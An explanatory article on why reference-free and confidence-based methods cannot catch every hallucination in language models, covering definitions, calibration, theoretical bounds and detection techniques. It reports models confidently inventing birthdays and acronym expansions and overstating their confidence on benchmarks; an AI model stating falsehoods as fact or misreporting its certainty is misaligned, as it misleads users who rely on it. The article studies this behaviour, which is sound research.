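# Why confidence-based and reference-free methods cannot catch all hallucinations in generative models

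## What counts as a hallucination, and what it means to check without a reference

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a fluent output that states something false as fact, such as a nonexistent book, an invented court ruling or a wrong date of birth. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are the best-known source of hallucinations. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that the leading models still give false answers even to short factual questions with one clear answer when they have no search engine or other tool to use.

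Checking each claim against a good source would expose many of these errors, but often no such source is available. Researchers have therefore built detectors that work without a reference. Some use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Others ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, or examine the network's internal activations as it writes. These detectors work to a degree, but whether any of them could catch every hallucination depends a good deal on how one defines "hallucination" and "without a reference".

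### How a model writes a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(wᵢ | w₁, w₂, …, wᵢ₋₁)

A sampling routine draws one token according to the model's next-token probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole passage, so *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) can treat a language model as a probability distribution over text.

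No step in this loop checks the output against the world. The true continuation is often also the likely one, because people wrote much of the training text to describe real things. But the sampling step uses only the model's probabilities and a random number. If those probabilities favor the wrong date for somebody's birthday, no later step corrects the error.

A search tool adds retrieved passages to the prompt as more text but doesn't change the generation loop. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (Ridder and Schilling, 2024) tested two small models from 2023 in this setup, with a relevant passage for half of the prompts and an irrelevant one for the other half. About 21% of the sentences from one model and 10% from the other had no basis in what the model had received.

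In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

### Four uses of the word

Nearly everyone would call those three dates hallucinations, but for different reasons, and those reasons would lead to different answers if the case changed a little. The word has four common meanings: any factual error, only an error stated with confidence, a departure from a source that the user supplied, or a wrong answer that is arbitrary, meaning it changes from one sample to the next. The first row of the table is the real case, and the others are invented variations on it.

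| What the model answers | Any factual error | Confident error | Departure from a supplied source | Arbitrary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different wrong dates | yes | yes | no source supplied | yes |
| "3 July" on every attempt | yes | yes | no source supplied | no |
| "I am not sure, perhaps 3 July" on every attempt | yes | no | no source supplied | no |
| "3 July", copied from a supplied document that is wrong | yes | yes | no | no |
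| The true date, although the supplied document gives 3 July | no | no | yes | no |

A detector that asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the answers disagree will flag the first row and pass the second. Passing the second row is a miss if every factual error counts as a hallucination, but correct if only arbitrary errors do.

The oldest of the four uses of "hallucination" is departure from a source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces this use to machine translation, where the word described translations unrelated to the original sentence, and then to automatic summaries. Writers on summaries later distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts and which may well be true. Once people began asking models questions without supplying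 a document, the word increasingly meant falsehood in general. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) covers both senses by defining hallucination as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by outside evidence.

Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination assumes a "reference world" that determines what is true, and that the definitions differ in which world they use. Suppose the prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summarization would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, but one who studies general question answering would not. Liu and colleagues also distinguish the reference world from the part of it that the model can read. When a factual question comes with no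 source text, the model can read none of that world, but its answer is still right or wrong.

Ridder and Schilling use a less common definition, in which a statement is a hallucination if it has no grounding in the training data or the prompt, even if it is true. This definition is hard to apply here because outsiders seldom have access to the training data, and *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) acknowledges that even someone with access might be unable to decide whether a statement qualifies.

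The arbitrary sense comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, in which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define confabulations as the subset of hallucinations that are both wrong and sensitive to irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring wrong one, under identical instructions. They deliberately exclude errors a model makes consistently, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

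### What researchers have been measuring

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined how the term is defined in the 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 36 (40%) defined it as any factual error, 32 (35%) as confident error, 19 (21%) as unfaithfulness to a supplied source, and 4 (4%) as output that contradicts itself. Only about a quarter of the papers treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Yet when Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors of such papers, 23 said the two should be distinguished, and 4 said their own work had done so.

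Kim and colleagues favour the confident-error definition, and they re-tested 14 published methods on two modest-sized open models to see which errors each method handled. To label the errors, they asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and sampling settings. If any variant produced the right answer, they called the original error a "semantic illusion". If none did, they called it a "confabulation", unless some reply expressed doubt. They classed those questions as expressed uncertainty and did not count them as hallucinations. The seven detectors that rely on uncertainty gave their highest average suspicion score to expressed uncertainty (0.61), followed by confabulations (0.54) and semantic illusions (0.43). When the variants included an invitation to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the wrongly answered questions, and the detectors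 missed half of those that remained.

Kim and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly detect doubt the model admits. The numbers support this less firmly than the wording suggests, because the seven methods differ from one another by more than the averages do. Each label also covers every variant of a question, while the detectors judge only the reply to the original wording. A question is labelled as expressed uncertainty if any variant drew an "I don't know", even if the original reply was a flat falsehood that a detector would be right to flag. The half that the detectors missed is harder to explain away, since in those cases the model kept asserting something false even when invited to decline.

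Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for a wrong answer that changes from sample to sample, whereas Kim and colleagues use it for a question that the model gets wrong under every variant they try. A model that gives the same false date every time confabulates only in Kim and colleagues' sense. The sotorasib answers fit Farquhar and colleagues' definition, but Kim and colleagues would classify them as semantic illusion.

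### With a reference and without one

A reference is information from outside the model that someone can use to check a claim, such as a document, a database, a labelled answer or a proof checker. For example, to check whether a model invented a citation, someone can look up the title in an index of publications, which is a reference. Without a reference, they can ask the model more questions about the paper and see whether its answers are consistent. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* studies the second method and acknowledges that the index would be more accurate if the only goal were to catch false citations.

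Methods of the second kind are reference-free. *HalluCounter* (2025), which presents one such detector, describes them as needing neither reference texts nor external knowledge bases. A method counts as reference-free if it consults no reference when it judges an output. Two kinds of detector are borderline cases.

Some detectors described as reference-free were trained on labelled answers. Ridder and Schilling had OpenAI's GPT-4o label thousands of generated sentences by comparing them with Wikipedia passages, then trained a small classifier to predict the labels from the internal states of the model that had written the sentences. They call the classifier reference-free because, once trained, it uses only those internal states. *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2024) likewise includes a label-trained method among the reference-free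 ones, for models that take images as input. This classification seems right, but the labels gave the detector information about the world that comparing repeated answers does not provide. Farquhar and colleagues stress that a detector trained on examples relies on future questions resembling them.

A check by a second model acting as judge is harder to classify. If the judge receives a source text along with the answer, the check is reference-based. If it receives only the question and the answer, it consults no document, but its training may have covered facts that the first model's training did not, so it can flag an error that the first model would repeat consistently. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) puts such judges in a separate category and notes that they inherit the judging model's failings. An argument about what one model's confidence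 can reveal does not automatically apply to such judges.

References also come in by another door, when researchers score a detector. The detector never receives the benchmark's answer key, but somebody has to decide which outputs were wrong, and usually a program does this by comparing each output with a short reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, show that such programs often apply a different definition from the one intended. For an answer *a* and a set of reference answers *R*, they write down two criteria:

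- unfaithful: *a* contains some claim that *R* does not support;
- factually wrong: *a* contains some claim that *R* contradicts, or some specific claim that is false.

The two criteria disagree when a correct answer adds a true detail. For example, if the answer key lists Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and the model correctly adds that the book came out in 1813, only the first criterion counts the answer as a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues collected human labels for 900 answers and found that the automatic labels agreed with the human annotator far less than a second human did. Most of the errors in labels based on strict faithfulness came from marking correct answers as hallucinations. A detector's published score therefore depends on the labelling rule as well as the detector.

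### Calibration is not discrimination

A confidence score is a number that should be high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Researchers can compute it from the model's probabilities, repeated answers, statements about itself, or internal states. It can be good in two quite different ways.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are right. Formally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every value p that the score takes. Discrimination is how well the score separates individual right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

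Yona and colleagues use a simple case to show that a model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. If it gives 1,000 answers, 600 are right and 400 are wrong, but all have the same score, so any threshold either keeps them all or rejects them all. A reader can use the scores to estimate how many answers are wrong, but not to identify them. Every pairing of a wrong answer with a right one is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

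A second score for the same 1,000 answers does better. It gives 90% confidence to 500 of them, of which 450 are right, and 30% to the other 500, of which 150 are right. Calibration is again perfect, and the AUROC rises to about 0.81. Rejecting the low group catches 350 of the 400 errors. It also throws away 150 correct answers, and 50 errors get through with 90% confidence attached. Nothing is wrong with the calibration in that group, since 90% confidence promises one error in ten. (The properties come apart in the other direction too. A score of 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one discriminates perfectly and is badly calibrated.)

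### The claim

The claim is that no method that works without a reference, including those that rely on the model's confidence, can be counted on to reject every false answer while accepting the true ones. The requirement to accept true answers is needed because a detector could otherwise catch every hallucination by rejecting every output, just as a model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood.

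A method that cannot catch all hallucinations can still catch many and be useful. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for their method over 30 combinations of models and tasks, and Yona and colleagues find that published figures for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee factuality, because it doesn't help when a model's answers are systematically wrong. One false answer that has the same score as a true one is enough to show that a method cannot catch every hallucination, but it doesn't show how common such errors are.

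The significance of the claim also depends on how hallucination is defined. If only arbitrary errors counted, comparing repeated answers would be the right way to look for them, and more samples or a better comparison might catch those it missed. If "confident error" meant an error with a high confidence score, the claim would be true by definition. Kim and colleagues avoid this by calling an answer confident if its wording expresses no doubt. The claim is substantive when a hallucination is any falsehood stated as fact, because that definition covers a model that wrongly answers "3 July" every time.

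## Is making things up intrinsic to generative language models?

DeepSeek-V3 got Adam Kalai's birthday wrong three times. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had already proved that errors of this kind can follow from learning to predict text well. The proof treats the model only as a probability distribution over text, so the result doesn't depend on how the network is built. It doesn't depend on bad training data either, because in the proof's idealized setting every training document is true.

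Their motivating example is the claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a place called Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. People often write sentences like this, so a program that suggests the next word on a phone should give them some probability, and it should offer "sandwich" after "tuna". If the program instead generates text by sampling from the same probabilities, it will state that a particular person ate a particular thing in a particular place. Almost every sentence that could be assembled this way is false, so a program that predicts lunch reports well is unreliable when it generates them.

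### From missing facts to false statements

The proof starts from a large set of plausible statements of one kind, such as all possible lunch reports. Some are facts and the rest are false. Each training document states one fact drawn at random, with some facts more likely to be drawn than others. The trained model then produces statements of the same kind without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala add three assumptions, here called sparsity, regularity and calibration.

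Sparsity means that false statements far outnumber facts. If Alexa ate one lunch on Tuesday, any report of that lunch that names a different dish or restaurant is false.

Regularity means that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact and has the same expected frequency in the source. The data therefore don't help identify which unseen statements are true. For example, someone who has read a million reports about other people's lunches still can't work out where Alexa ate.

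Kalai and Vempala use "calibration" in an unusual sense, comparing the probability that a model generates a statement with the statement's frequency in the source, rather than confidence with the share of right answers. They make this comparison across all statements that the model generates with the same probability. Suppose there are exactly 50 statements that the model generates with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each. Together they make up 5% of the model's output, and if the model is calibrated, they also make up 5% of the source. Some of the 50 may never occur in the source, as long as the others occur often enough to bring the total to 5%.

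The missing mass is the share of the source that falls on facts absent from the training data. If it is 20%, a calibrated model has to assign close to 20% of its probability to unseen statements. (Calibration allows some probability to move from unseen statements to seen ones that the model generates equally often, but the unseen ones are so numerous that the shift is tiny.) Under regularity, the model cannot direct this 20% toward the unseen facts, and under sparsity, an unseen statement chosen blindly is nearly always false. So about 20% of the output is false.

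Alan Turing found a way to estimate the missing mass from the facts that appear exactly once in the data. It can't be measured directly because it concerns facts that nobody collected. Suppose the data contain 1,000 observations, and 200 facts appear once. If we remove each observation in turn, in 200 cases its fact doesn't appear among the other 999, so it would have been new to someone who had seen only those. The estimated chance that the next observation contains a new fact is therefore 200/1,000, or 20%. On average, a fact with frequency p adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the share of n observations whose facts appear once, and p(1 − p)ⁿ to the missing mass. The two differ only by a factor of 1 − p.

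The estimated missing mass is the number of facts that appear only once divided by the number of observations, not by the number of distinct facts. If 200 of 1,000 observations are facts that appear only once, and the other 800 cover 100 facts that appear eight times each, then two thirds of the distinct facts appear only once, but the estimated missing mass is 20%.

Kalai and Vempala's bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

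false share of output ≥ (facts seen once)/n − miscalibration − 3f/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The term f is an upper limit on the ratio of facts to falsehoods. With 1,000 observations and a 99% guarantee (δ = 0.01), the last term is 0.196, which cancels almost all of the 20%. The last term shrinks to 0.006 with a million observations, of which 200,000 are facts seen once. If there are also 100,000 falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model must make false statements at least 19% of the time.

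No one can prove a much higher minimum hallucination rate from these assumptions. Kalai and Vempala construct a crude model that memorizes the training facts. In this example, it repeats them 80% of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. With enough data, the model is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most 20% of its output is false.

### Generating an answer and judging one

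The 2024 proof leaves out prompts and does not analyse the option of saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, covers both by starting from the simpler task of deciding whether a finished statement is valid. Anyone who has a calibrated model that generates only valid statements can also use it to recognize valid statements, so if recognizing them is hard, generating only valid ones must be hard too. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the same argument in a peer-reviewed version.

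Half of the items in their recognition test are valid statements drawn from the source, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model's verdict on an item is "valid" if it would generate that item with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the inequality is

error rate of output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − miscalibration

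Miscalibration now means only the difference between the model and the source in the total probability of all statements above the threshold.

Misclassification can happen in two ways, and both lead to false output. If an error is classified as valid, the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, while its weight in the test is only half of 1/|E|, which gives the factor of 2. If a valid statement is classified as an error, its probability under the model is below the 1/|E| threshold, and its weight in the test is half its probability in the source. A calibrated model assigns the statements below the threshold the same total probability as the source does. The valid statements among them can each account for at most 1/|E| of that total, or |V|/|E| together, so the rest goes to errors.

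Suppose the training data contains no birthdays for a group of people, and a model picks one of these people and one of 365 dates, with every combination equally likely. There are 364 errors for each valid statement. Every statement's probability is just below the threshold, so the verdict is always "error", which is wrong for the valid half of the test. With no miscalibration, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.73%. The true rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

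A base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, should have little miscalibration because its training rewards it for giving high probability to real text. If the statements above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by one constant would improve the fit, so a model at an optimum has no such gap. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 also suggest this. On a multiple-choice exam, the base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and the match became worse after reinforcement learning. But as Kalai and Vempala note, this is calibration on exam answers, and their own kind of calibration is too laborious to measure for many models.

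For arbitrary facts, the inequality again gives a lower bound on hallucination that depends on the share of facts seen once. Here the model answers questions, and its training data may contain many examples of "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The theorem behind this figure subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. That is 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the 20% figure is approximately right only when the training set is very large.

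### What if the model is not calibrated?

These results concern calibrated models, but Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that making a model uncalibrated helps only if it also stops producing new statements. They keep sparsity and the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but drop the assumption about expected frequencies. They also replace calibration with innovation, the probability that the model generates a statement absent from its training data.

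All training statements are true in this setting, so a false statement has to be new, and hallucination implies innovation. For the converse, let K be the largest number of facts that the source can contain and |U| the number of unseen statements. At most K of the unseen statements are true, and each has the same chance, so that chance is at most K/|U|. If the model gives any probability to even one unseen statement, then

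P(the model hallucinates at all) ≥ 1 − K/|U|

With 1,000 facts and 1,000,000 unseen statements, the probability that a model hallucinates is 99.9%. This probability is over the possible worlds that fit the training data, and a model counts as hallucinating even if only one in a trillion of its outputs is false.

Das and Srivastava therefore also bound the rate. For any δ between K/|U| and 1,

P(false share of output ≥ innovation × (1 − K/(δ|U|))) ≥ 1 − δ

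With δ = 0.01 and the same numbers, K/(δ|U|) is 1,000/10,000, or 0.1. So with probability at least 99%, at least 90% of the model's novel output is false. This is because at most 0.1% of the novel output is true on average over the possible worlds, and a share that averages at most 0.1% can exceed 10% in at most 1% of cases.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the required certainty rises. With probability 99.9%, Das and Srivastava guarantee only that at least one part in 1,001 of the novel output is false. A model may spread its novel output so widely that 1,000 facts cannot cover it, or it may concentrate the output on one statement, which is then false with probability at least 99.9%.

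They also return to missing mass, but without the assumption about frequencies the result is weak. In the example, a perfectly calibrated model faces a missing mass of 20%, yet the result guarantees, at the 99% level, only that at least about one in 10,000 of its statements will be false. That is far below the 20% that a reader might infer from Kalai and Vempala's title. The finding about innovation is stronger. Disturbing a model's calibration does not prevent false statements if the model still makes arbitrary new claims, because most of those claims will be false.

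To test this, Das and Srivastava trained n-gram models, which predict each word from only the few words before it. One set of models learned from a sample of 10,000 records, each with a name, date of birth, birthplace, degree, university, job and employer. They counted any generated record outside the 10,000 as false. Every novel record was false, which Das and Srivastava acknowledge one might have expected.

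Das and Srivastava's other experiment used 2,350 customer reviews of at most 20 words. They trained models that used sequences of two to seven words, then had a human and four language models judge the generated texts. The share of texts that were new closely tracked the share that the judges rejected. However, the judges only had to decide whether a text was, or could be, a review. They would accept a fluent review that praises a restaurant for a dish it never served, and might reject an accurate but garbled one. The experiment shows that models with very little context tend to write badly when they aren't copying, but it offers hardly any evidence about whether what they write is false. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

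### Where the assumptions fail

These proofs depend mostly on the assumption of regularity, which is false for much of what people ask a language model. Perhaps nobody has written down that 17 is less than 124,398, but a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can still get it right. Kalai and Vempala explicitly exclude such facts and see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about them. Even lunches can be partly predictable. If many people eat the same thing in the same place every day, a model can learn their habits and produce true reports about days missing from its data.

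Das and Srivastava have a version of their theorems that accounts for such patterns. If the data make some unseen statements up to r times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement, K/|U| becomes rK/|U|. In the example with 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, r = 100 lowers the 99.9% figure to 90%, and r = 1,000 lowers it to zero. A rule of arithmetic can easily make some unseen statements 1,000 times as likely to be true as the average one.

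Ordinary sentences are an even clearer exception. Most sentences that an assistant writes have probably never appeared before word for word, so its innovation rate is high when measured by exact strings. If regularity held for strings, most of those sentences would be false, and they clearly aren't. Kalai and Vempala avoid the problem by classifying each document by the fact it expresses, whatever its wording. Das and Srivastava suggest counting a statement as new only if its meaning is far from everything in the training data. Yet in their framework a "fact" is a statement that the source can produce, so a correct inference that no source document would ever contain still counts as a hallucination.

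The bound based on facts seen once is also uninformative about facts that recur in the training data. Country capitals appear often, and Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely get them wrong. Authors, publishers and indexes all repeat the titles of books and articles, so models should rarely get these wrong either, but invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Both papers attribute this to the network's limited capacity, since it must also store a great many other facts, and note that a database of titles built from the same training data would be more reliable. The explanation is plausible, but it means that missing mass does not account for this kind of hallucination.

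The validity inequality also covers errors caused by a poor model, since such a model fails the recognition test too. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. A better method can therefore remove this error, but reasoning cannot recover a stranger's birthday that is not in the training data.

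How much of a model's output the theorems cover therefore depends on how common arbitrary, rarely stated facts are. Kalai and Vempala mention the minutes of public meetings as a likely place to find them. They also point out that in many collections, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows, in which case more data would not shrink the missing mass. But their figure of one half for lunch reports is an assumption, and Das and Srivastava note that developers of commercial models seldom let outsiders see the training data.

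### Inevitable only for base models

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a system with a question-answer database and a calculator. It answers "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" from the database and "3+8" with the calculator, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. The bound doesn't apply to this system because it imitates human text very poorly and is therefore badly calibrated. Das and Srivastava's theorems don't apply either, because it makes no arbitrary new claims. On this view, hallucination is inevitable only for base models. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues conclude that language models need not hallucinate because they can abstain when uncertain.

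They add that abstaining may take less ability than answering. A small model with no Māori in its training data can decline every question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to sort the questions it can answer from those it can't.

The database system shows that a program can output text without ever making things up, but people who ask whether hallucination is inevitable usually mean a system that will discuss almost any subject. The database system makes no errors because somebody filled the database with correct answers and each question is either in it or not. A general assistant has no such list, so it needs some way to determine, for each question, whether the likely answer rests on training data or on a blind choice. Abstaining when uncertain works only as well as the measure of uncertainty, and a model may show no uncertainty about a false claim it learned from many documents.

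Models still invent facts after extensive further training. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong answer, one of which was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and none abstained or asked for the context. Kalai and colleagues blame this partly on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. If they are right, the tendency to invent facts comes from the base model's training and persists because of developers' later choices.

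### Arguments from computability

Some authors argue that hallucination is inevitable, without making any assumptions about training data. Karpowicz (2025) reviews several of these arguments in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. Xu and colleagues (2024) define hallucination as a mismatch between a computable model and a computable function that gives the true answers. They show that language models cannot learn every computable function, and conclude that the models will inevitably hallucinate.

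The classic way to prove results of this kind is diagonalization. The method is to list the possible models as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and the possible questions as Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on, then define a truth function that differs from Mᵢ on Qᵢ for every i. For example, if M₁ answers "yes" to Q₁, the true answer is "no". Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question, and if each model appears on the list infinitely often, it is wrong about infinitely many. The truth function is computable if every model on the list always finishes its answer and some program can print the list.

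The mathematics is hard to fault, but it has little bearing on ordinary factual errors such as wrong birthdays. The truth function is constructed only to contradict the models and need not match the facts that people ask about. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination because it does not match the true answer, so the database system above would hallucinate constantly. Finally, a model could be wrong about infinitely many questions without anyone ever asking one of them, for example if it failed on exactly one question of each length above a million words.

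Suzuki and colleagues (2025) accept that hallucinations are inevitable but show, in Karpowicz's summary, that they can still become statistically negligible if the training data are good enough and plentiful enough. This is consistent with the result of Xu and colleagues, which concerns whether a mismatch exists rather than how probable it is. The probability matters more in practice. However, the data may never be plentiful enough for arbitrary facts if a constant fraction of facts appears only once in collections of any size.

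Banerjee and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model cannot detect and remove its own hallucinations. They use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a model with an incomplete training set cannot verify its responses. They also relate detecting hallucinations to the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. A user can ask a language model whether a program will stop, so a detector that correctly judged every possible answer would solve the halting problem.

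This argument rules out a detector that is right about every conceivable claim, but not one that is right about every birthday or one that may reply "cannot tell". It applies equally to detectors that can consult reference texts, so it cannot explain why reference-free methods would do worse.

Karpowicz's theorem concerns how a network combines partial knowledge. He models the network's components as bidders that compete to influence the answer. When they all compete over a fact they share, no rule for combining them can at the same time report their knowledge truthfully, add no unsupported confidence, keep every component involved and give the best available answer. He counts an answer as a hallucination if it has more confidence than the components supplied. Karpowicz acknowledges that such an answer may be true, so the theorem does not show that a model must state falsehoods.

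### Is everything a model writes invented?

A more radical view is that a language model makes everything up and that some of it happens to be true. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater defend a version of this in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without concern for the truth. They argue that "hallucination" is misleading because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, whereas a language model produces true and false output by the same process.

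A language model produces true and false outputs by the same process, but it doesn't follow that the true ones are true by luck. A weather service runs the same equations whether its forecast turns out right or wrong, and nobody calls the right forecasts accidents. Whether a process is right by luck depends on how often it is right, and why. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong but often get an obscure person's birthday wrong. According to the statistical results, the difference comes from how often people have written the fact down. Most of those people were trying to describe the world, so the model's probabilities carry information about it.

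Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that their charge is about aims, not reliability. A gossip who doesn't care about the truth may still pass on many true stories. Indifference to truth seems a fair description of a base model's training, which rewards likely text whether or not it is true. It fits less well once developers reward a model for correct answers. Either way, someone deciding which statements to believe needs to know how reliable the model is, and the dispute about aims does not settle that.

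A base model that gives a wrong date for a birthday it never saw in training has not malfunctioned as a predictor of text, so a detector may have no malfunction to find and must look for some other difference between true and false output. Under the regularity condition in Kalai and Vempala's theorems, a model cannot distinguish unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, but it may still be able to distinguish unseen statements from facts that appeared hundreds of times in its training data. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no conflict between their result and experiments in which a model's own probabilities, or its answers to further questions, help expose its hallucinations.

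## How confidence and agreement are turned into a detector

A reference-free detector gives each answer a score and flags the answer as suspect if the score is beyond a chosen cut-off. How the detector can compute that score often depends on access to the model. People who run an open model on their own machines can inspect everything, but companies that sell access may return only the text.

### Token probabilities

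The cheapest score reuses numbers that the model computed while writing. For a prompt x and an answer s with n tokens, the log-probability of the whole answer is

log P(s | x) = log P(s₁ | x) + log P(s₂ | s₁, x) + … + log P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁, x)

Each extra token can only lower this sum, so a long true sentence may look more doubtful than a short false one. Researchers therefore often divide the sum by the number of tokens. Farquhar and colleagues note that this correction has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification. Researchers can also score a sentence by its least likely token, since a wrong name or date may be the only unlikely token in it.

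These scores assume that a model without the relevant knowledge spreads its probability over many continuations. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares the openings "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". Messi probably appears often in the training data, so the model gives "footballer" a high probability. For John Smith, many professions are about equally likely, so sampling will probably pick a false one.

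Probability can also spread across different wordings of the same answer. A model may put all its probability on Paris as the capital of France, but divide it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". Each wording then looks uncertain, even though they all give the same answer.

These scores take almost no computation, but they need output probabilities, which a commercial service may withhold. Manakul and colleagues ran GPT-3's text through other, open models and used their probabilities instead. Some of these substitutes did little better than guessing, probably because models differ in style, so a word that is ordinary for one can be improbable for another.

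### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had the model judge its own answers. Their prompt repeats the question, adds the model's answer as a "proposed answer", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The detector records the probability that the model gives to "(A)", which they call P(True). This needs one more pass through the model and access to its probabilities. The different ways of saying "Paris" no longer matter much, because the model now chooses between two replies.

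The method relies on a model being better at judging answers than at producing them. In tests on trivia, arithmetic and programming, the largest model (52 billion parameters) was right far more often on answers with P(True) above 0.5 than on its answers overall. Without worked examples in the prompt, though, most P(True) values were near 0.5 and calibration was poor. Adding twenty examples with correct verdicts improved calibration, but someone had to know which of the example answers were right.

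Kadavath and colleagues also tried showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them. In their example, the question is who the third president of the United States was, and the model judges "James Monroe" after seeing samples that include "Thomas Jefferson" twice and "James Monroe" once. This improved the model's judgments considerably on short answers and less on long ones, but it requires generating five answers instead of one.

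### Confidence stated in words

A user who can see only a model's text output can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase. This works with any model that follows instructions and uses only a few extra tokens. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes the model's earlier answer and lists ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

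When a model states its confidence, that statement is also generated text, so it is useful only if training has made it depend on whether the answer is right. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes results suggesting that models instead imitate the way people in the training data express confidence.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models. Some questions were unknowable without having been at a particular place, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each reply had to contain a letter from A to D and a probability. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses blindly among four options and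 always states 25% can expect 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than they would have by guessing blindly and reporting their confidence honestly, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on accuracy and discrimination. Yona and colleagues' perfectly calibrated model, which always states 60%, would score 0.24, which is worse than the blind guesser. So a score above 0.1875 doesn't prove miscalibration. A calibrated model cannot expect a score above 0.25, however, so Flash-Lite's result does reveal a real problem, which the researchers trace mainly to overconfidence on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words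 from books.

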